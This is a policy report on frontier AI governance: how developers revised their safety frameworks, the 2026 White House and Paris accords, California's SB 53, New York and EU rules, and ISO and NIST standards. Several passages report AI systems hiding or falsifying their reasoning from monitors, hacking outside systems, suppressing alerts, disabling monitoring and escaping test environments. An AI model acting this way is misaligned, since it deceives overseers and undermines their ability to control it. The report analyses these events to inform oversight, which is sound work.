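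Companies did not mention 118 of the 392 material changes (30%) at all. For another 134, they gave only a vague indication, such as a statement that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, without saying which ones. Including these gives the stricter figure of 64%. On that stricter count, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

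Zhu's counts for the 2025 and 2026 revisions at the three best-known developers are as follows:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified (strict) | Not mentioned at all (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to second (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
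| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |

Anthropic made the largest change. It had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks acceptable. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, and gave competition as the main reason. But Zhu found that it never mentioned dropping a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also didn't say that it had moved its security audit commitments to another document.

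That reason has some merit, but Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the original promise in 2023. It withdrew the promise while rivals were pressing ahead, which is when a promise to stop matters most.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Stelling and colleagues worry that companies that measure risk against one another could lower their standards together. OpenAI also weakened an earlier commitment to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The second version contains only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes does not mention this.

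Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous abilities. One threshold had covered AI that substantially accelerates AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. An outsider who learned that research had become three times as fast would have known that the model had probably crossed that threshold. The new wording refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", which gives Google DeepMind more room to decide whether a model has crossed it. However, the company's 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

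Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as an improvement, slightly under half of all changes were for the worse. The 64% figure falls to 49% if the unit is a section of the framework instead of a single commitment. Zhu was the only human coder. The others were versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study. Their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, although the main results held up.

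Even a perfect count of changes in the text would not show what happened inside the companies, because staff may continue a practice after it disappears from the framework, or may never have followed it. The study does show that someone who relies on a developer's own summary will miss many of the changes. A simple remedy is to publish a copy with every change marked, as Anthropic has done for five smaller revisions.

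### New promises in late 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 came after several incidents in which models under test got into outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each company committed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems
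- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it provides for no penalties and no supervising agency. It also doesn't set qualifications for auditors or specify what the board committee should do about a serious problem. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that companies don't have to publish their audit results. The public might therefore never find out if a company broke its promise by ignoring a bad audit.

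The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by requiring each company to have someone from outside check its controls. It leaves out the public reporting that Wang and colleagues recommended. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

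The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
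| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to review whether it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

The last item is weaker than the others because, according to Reuters, the White House statement says only that companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting by then. Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, the deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, since from January a journalist can ask each of the six who its auditor is.

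The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, covers some of what the accord omits. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories also agreed to put non-sensitive test results, in a standard format, in a shared public repository. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

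The French presidency's statement on the Paris Call gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) names ten companies that signed, including Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are not among them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements.

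### Doubts among employees

Employees can see things that published frameworks don't reveal. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

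Part of the problem is that testing is becoming less reliable. Researchers have often monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or produced a misleading version for the people monitoring them. This threatens the procedure that frameworks describe, because decisions based on thresholds depend on accurate test results.

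Some of the employees think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security.

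These sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of the workforce. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Even so, the account is some of the best public evidence about what happens inside the companies. They have held back models they could presumably have sold for a lot of money, which suggests voluntary restraint is real, but not all of the employees closest to the decisions trust it to last.

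### The case for developers' own measures

One advantage of a company policy is that the company can change it quickly. Zhu found nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the first from September 2023, and few legislatures could amend a law that often. But the freedom to correct a mistake quickly also lets a company drop a promise that has become expensive.

Developers can also act on their technical knowledge immediately, by running a test as soon as training produces a new ability or changing a filter when they see in their logs how people get around it. Much of what outsiders know about testing for dangerous abilities comes from methods that developers tried and published. Wang and colleagues, who criticize how the 2023 commitments turned out, accept that voluntary measures let companies experiment with different approaches and apply a single approach across several countries.

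The best argument for voluntary measures may be that legislators have copied them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks in 2023, about two years before California passed a law requiring large developers to have one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for one too. Anthropic has since gone further than California requires by promising a list of changes with each update to the document it wrote to comply with the law. But it has withdrawn three earlier versions of that document, so nobody outside the company can check the list against them.

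Making voluntary promises legally binding can weaken them. Under California's law, a developer that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less, or to write "may" where they would once have written "will".

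## Laws that make developers publish a safety plan and follow it

Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework may also be breaking California law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires these developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but doesn't specify how safe a model must be. This makes it a form of management-based regulation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a more demanding one.

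### Who has to do what under SB 53

The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can pass the threshold by further training an existing model. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little could train a frontier model and have much lighter duties.

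The act is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Wrong tax advice from an accounting chatbot falls outside this definition, even if it costs customers a lot of money.

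A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. Because the company only has to describe its approach, the act sets few minimum requirements. For example, a developer that never uses outside assessors could arguably comply by stating that it doesn't use them.

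Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report covers facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the original for five years.

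Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries give the state some information about unreleased models, but the office has no right under the act to examine the models.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

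Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can enforce. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. In 2025, a developer that skipped the test to meet a launch date would have faced some embarrassment if anyone found out. Now the state's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is.

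The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Developers can still change their frameworks, but they have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could loosen its framework, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The act doesn't require a list of changes, and Zhu's study of earlier revisions suggests that a company's own explanation will often omit some changes.

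The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. Multiple violations could raise the total, but the act has no rule for counting them. If a company skipped the same test for ten models, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or ten. I suspect developers worry more about the publicity and disclosures that a state lawsuit would bring than about the fine.

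### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury
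- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Theft of a frontier model's weights would therefore not be reportable under this list until somebody got hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the bar for reporting as high, with only deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised qualifying. That summary omits deception by a model, which can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

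The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much depends on these definitions. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage is not on the list. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls. The exception for tests might not apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and not their honesty. But the deception would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and whether it did is debatable. A later discovery seems closer to the definition. The state says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

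Outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed an incident report in either case, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the reports, with names removed, starting in January 2027.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who is protected. An engineer who works on something else and discovers a cover-up has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

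The protection is fairly strong for employees who qualify. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

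### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a fifth of the time California normally allows. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, which might let New York adjust some details without passing a new law.

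New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that it prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Such a ban lets a court consider whether a model was safe enough to release, while under SB 53 a court mostly considers whether the company did what it said it would.

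Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. CSIS groups it with the California and New York laws because all three require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three also include incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, starting in 2028. A developer can probably write one framework for all three states, but it will have to meet New York's reporting deadline for any incident that counts in both California and New York.

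### The European Union's version

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers have further duties if their model has "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

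Those developers must test their models, including by attacking them to find flaws, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate is the biggest difference from SB 53. A developer that follows a weak framework can comply with the California law but could still breach the EU rules by doing too little about the risk.

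The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. The chapter on safety and security works roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a framework that says in advance what level of risk it will accept, and gives it to the EU's AI Office.
2. It assesses each model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
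3. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. It normally needs independent outside evaluators as well, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where it can't find anyone qualified.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, which includes a description of how the model should behave.
5. It reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. A serious security breach, including theft of the weights, has a limit of 5 days whether or not anyone is injured.

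The chapter is detailed enough that METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used it as the main basis for a sample framework for an imaginary developer. But under the Code, developers choose how much risk is acceptable, so they can still set themselves easy targets.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

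| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| **Revenue threshold** | $500 million for most duties | $500 million | None |
| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
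| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who enforces it** | Attorney General | Attorney General, with rules from the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The duties began in August 2025, but these enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Models on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

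Tougher rules may delay products. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released frontier models late, or not at all, in both the EU and the UK. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the act can't be the whole explanation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

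OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at this level. These are meant to stop the model from doing things like deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not put them in place and had therefore broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

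OpenAI replied that it had complied. In the system card, it called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column explaining the danger, but the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI has some support from another passage, under which a model with long-range autonomy will need a report on misalignment safeguards if it also reaches High in any tracked category. For cybersecurity, this rule would be largely redundant if High capability already required the safeguards by itself, though it would still matter for biology. I think the critics have the better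 reading, because the requirement is specific and unconditional. Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's case, says that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the language unambiguous.

Much of the case depends on that reading, because OpenAI conceded many of the facts. It was monitoring internal use of the model, but only after that use had taken place. The system card says this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

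OpenAI's claim about autonomy is also hard to check. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and its internal experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This finding does not show that the model could plan and carry out an attack without direction.

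SB 53's good-faith exception applies to statements, not to a failure to follow the framework. If a court adopted the critics' reading, OpenAI's sincerity might reduce the penalty but wouldn't excuse the breach. But being too strict is risky, because OpenAI classified the model as High as a precaution, and a company that expects to be punished after a cautious classification has a reason to choose a lower one next time.

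The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No independent body had the job of settling the question before release, so OpenAI could act on its own interpretation.

A more serious dispute of this kind followed the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to have reached Critical, the framework's highest level. At that level, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify by carrying out a novel cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The agents had found a previously unknown vulnerability and worked without human direction, which fits part of the definition. But the framework sets no threshold for how well defended a "hardened" target must be or how new a "novel" strategy must be.

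California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how the company tested models it knew to be dangerous. The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled yet.

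Bonta's choice of claims may reflect SB 53's limits. The unfair competition claim carries penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but the state is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework or fails to report. Unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the state's argument.

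### Complying by promising less

A company can avoid disputes like this one by writing a framework that is hard to break, and Gallagher argues that Anthropic did so. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic was following it, but the public wouldn't learn much from that finding.

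SB 53 also partly covers the voluntary policy. It bans frontier developers from making any misleading statement about how they manage catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could be penalized for describing safeguards that didn't exist. But Anthropic can break or withdraw a voluntary promise without violating a framework.

Vague wording also gives developers a say in when their duties begin. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that those for Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that it had done additional safety tests. A week afterwards, it released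 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, though Google hadn't said so.

Specific thresholds are easier to enforce, but they can encourage companies to aim just below them. In August 2025, xAI said in its framework that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The coding model came out before SB 53 took effect, but the same release today could expose xAI to a fine. Any clear threshold creates that risk, which gives companies a reason not to write one.

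Legal penalties may also affect how a company interprets its tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, the pressure could grow if finding a model dangerous leads to legal duties as well as commercial delay.

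Supporters of SB 53 see its flexibility as an advantage. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, argues that disclosure leaves room for experimentation and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. I find this a persuasive argument against writing particular tests into a statute, since tests chosen in 2025 would probably have been obsolete by 2026. It is a less persuasive argument against setting any minimum standard, because a law could require safeguards to be adequate, as the EU does, and leave the methods to experts.

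The flexible approach also depends on someone finding out when a company breaks its plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Codex dispute, for example, began because a watchdog compared two documents that OpenAI itself had published, and it might not have arisen if OpenAI had said less in its system card.

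### Evidence of effect

Very little public evidence shows whether these laws have made AI safer. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect yet.

The leading developers already published frameworks and system cards before January 2026, so comparing documents from before and after that date would not settle what effect the law had. The law probably matters most for companies that had published little. Among the leaders, the changes Zhu counted went in both directions. Anthropic's separate compliance document is a clearer effect of the law, though not an encouraging one.

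Official figures on incidents and whistleblowers should start to appear in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General begin their yearly reports. A low number of incidents could mean that developers had few serious problems, that they did not report the ones they had, or that the law's definition of an incident excluded most of them.

The lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident could matter a great deal. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 times it lost control of its agents in testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control that causes no death or injury doesn't count as a critical safety incident unless it fits one of the other categories. The Attorney General had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and a subpoena can cover events that fall below the reporting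 threshold.

### Proposals to strengthen California's law

In November 2026, researchers and the state government both published advice on what California should do next. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), with Scott Singer as lead author, presents SB 53 as a way to deal with a dilemma: rules made too early may entrench bad policy, and rules made too late may leave people unprotected. On this view, the law mainly produces evidence to guide later laws. Singer and his colleagues say three early choices will affect how useful that evidence is: which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information.

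The study supports SB 53 but calls it a first step. It says California needs better capacity to evaluate models and needs to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. It also says the state should make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These close links to the organisations involved give the study practical knowledge, but they are also a reason to compare its advice with that of outsiders.

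Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for recommendations in September, after the summer's cyberattacks. The state's Government Operations Agency worked with outside experts to prepare the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report's main proposals would address several of the weaknesses in SB 53.

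**Baseline standards.** The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency throughout training, development and deployment. Independent organisations licensed by the state would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. A company could then no longer comply by promising very little. The effect would depend on how demanding the standards were and whether officials could update them quickly enough.

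**Incident reports.** CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Even 48 hours may be slow for autonomous agents. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so even if OpenAI had noticed it immediately, a report filed at the deadline would have arrived when the attack was nearly over.

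**Emergency shutdown.** State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers would also have to show that they could shut their models down. A shutdown order could work well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it would do much less about stolen weights or a model that anyone can download.

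**AI that designs its successors.** Random Lengths News reports that California would gain the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The limit would be hard to set because engineers already use AI for much of their ordinary work. One possible measure is in OpenAI's framework, which puts the Critical level for self-improvement at the point where AI causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. However, a regulator that waited several months for confirmation might act too late. A cap that applied only in California could also give developers elsewhere an advantage.

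None of these recommendations is binding. The legislature can introduce bills to enact them when it returns on 7 December 2026. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto those bills.

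## Technical standards and certificates

A law that requires "adequate" safeguards leaves open what counts as adequate. In many industries a committee of experts settles this in a technical standard, and companies that follow the standard can pay an outside firm to certify them. AI companies have been able to get such a certificate since the end of 2023, but it covers how a company manages its work. Standards for how well an AI product must perform are mostly unfinished.

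### How a committee writes a standard

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI. It writes AI standards with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The national bodies nominate experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. A standard goes through roughly these stages:

1. A national body proposes a standard, and the members vote on whether to start work.
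2. A working group writes a draft, and the committee revises it until most objections are gone.
3. The national bodies collect comments and vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. The experts deal with the comments, sometimes hold a final vote, and send the text to ISO for publication.
5. The members review the standard at least every five years, and keep, revise or withdraw it.

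This typically takes about three years. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC follow a similar process, and their joint committee on AI is JTC 21.

A large technology company can pay several engineers to attend standards meetings for years, which few charities can afford. Thomas says that industry participants make up most of the private bodies that write the EU's AI standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked into a complaint about JTC 21's transparency and mix of experts.

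Other groups do have some say. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on the first European AI standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Any stakeholder in a member country can comment on a draft, even without belonging to the national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. But a union that comments on a nearly finished draft will probably have less influence on it than an engineer who spent two years writing it.

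CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure to speed up AI standards. If a draft passes the public enquiry, the committee can skip the final vote and defer the comments to the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

### Standards for products and standards for companies

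The European standard for bicycle helmets is a product standard. A laboratory drops the helmet onto an anvil at a set speed, and the helmet fails if the peak deceleration exceeds 250 times gravity. Two laboratories that test the same model should get about the same result, and a parent who knows nothing about helmets can rely on that result.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. A company that follows it must have an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people, run internal audits, and correct the problems they find. An annex lists controls, such as keeping records of where training data came from, and the company must justify leaving any out. The standard sets no maximum error rate and includes no pass/fail tests for models.

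The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, also concerns how a company works. NIST divides the work into four functions:

- **govern**: decide who is responsible and what the policies are
- **map**: work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm
- **measure**: test and track the risks
- **manage**: decide what to do about them

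NIST issues no certificate for its framework, and a company can use whichever parts it likes. This flexibility may help a small firm, but a customer can't learn much from a supplier's statement that it "aligns with" the framework.

Product standards are harder to write for AI than for helmets. A helmet only has to protect the head, while a general chatbot may give tax advice and write software. Developers can also train a model on a published test, which makes the model's score less informative. Narrow products, such as software that reads chest X-rays, are better suited to standards because experts can agree on the right answers and on which mistakes matter most.

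### What a buyer learns from a 42001 certificate

Suppose two companies sell accounting chatbots. The first allows at most 5 serious tax errors per 10,000 conversations, and the second allows 50. Each company tests every new version, records the results and fixes versions that miss its own target. Both could get a 42001 certificate, even though the second company allows ten times as many serious errors.

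The certificate still has some value to the accounting firm. To award it, a certifier reads the supplier's documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records, then returns each year during the certificate's three-year term. This gives the firm some evidence that the supplier assesses risks and follows up on faults, which a disorganised supplier would struggle to fake for long. The firm should also read the scope statement, because the certificate may cover only one department or product.

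A certificate also depends on the certifier's competence. Eswatini's standards authority is considering AI certification but will first need validated assessment methods, qualified staff and accreditation, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*.

Anthropic announced that it had an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. In September 2026 it was one of four developers that confirmed models had escaped from test environments, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A company can run an orderly management system and still fail to contain a model, so the escapes don't show that the certifier made a mistake. For the same reason, a buyer who wants to know how a model behaves should also ask for test results, and preferably run some tests of its own.

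### How a voluntary standard gains force

Legislators can write a standard into law. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. California only requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it incorporates national and international standards.

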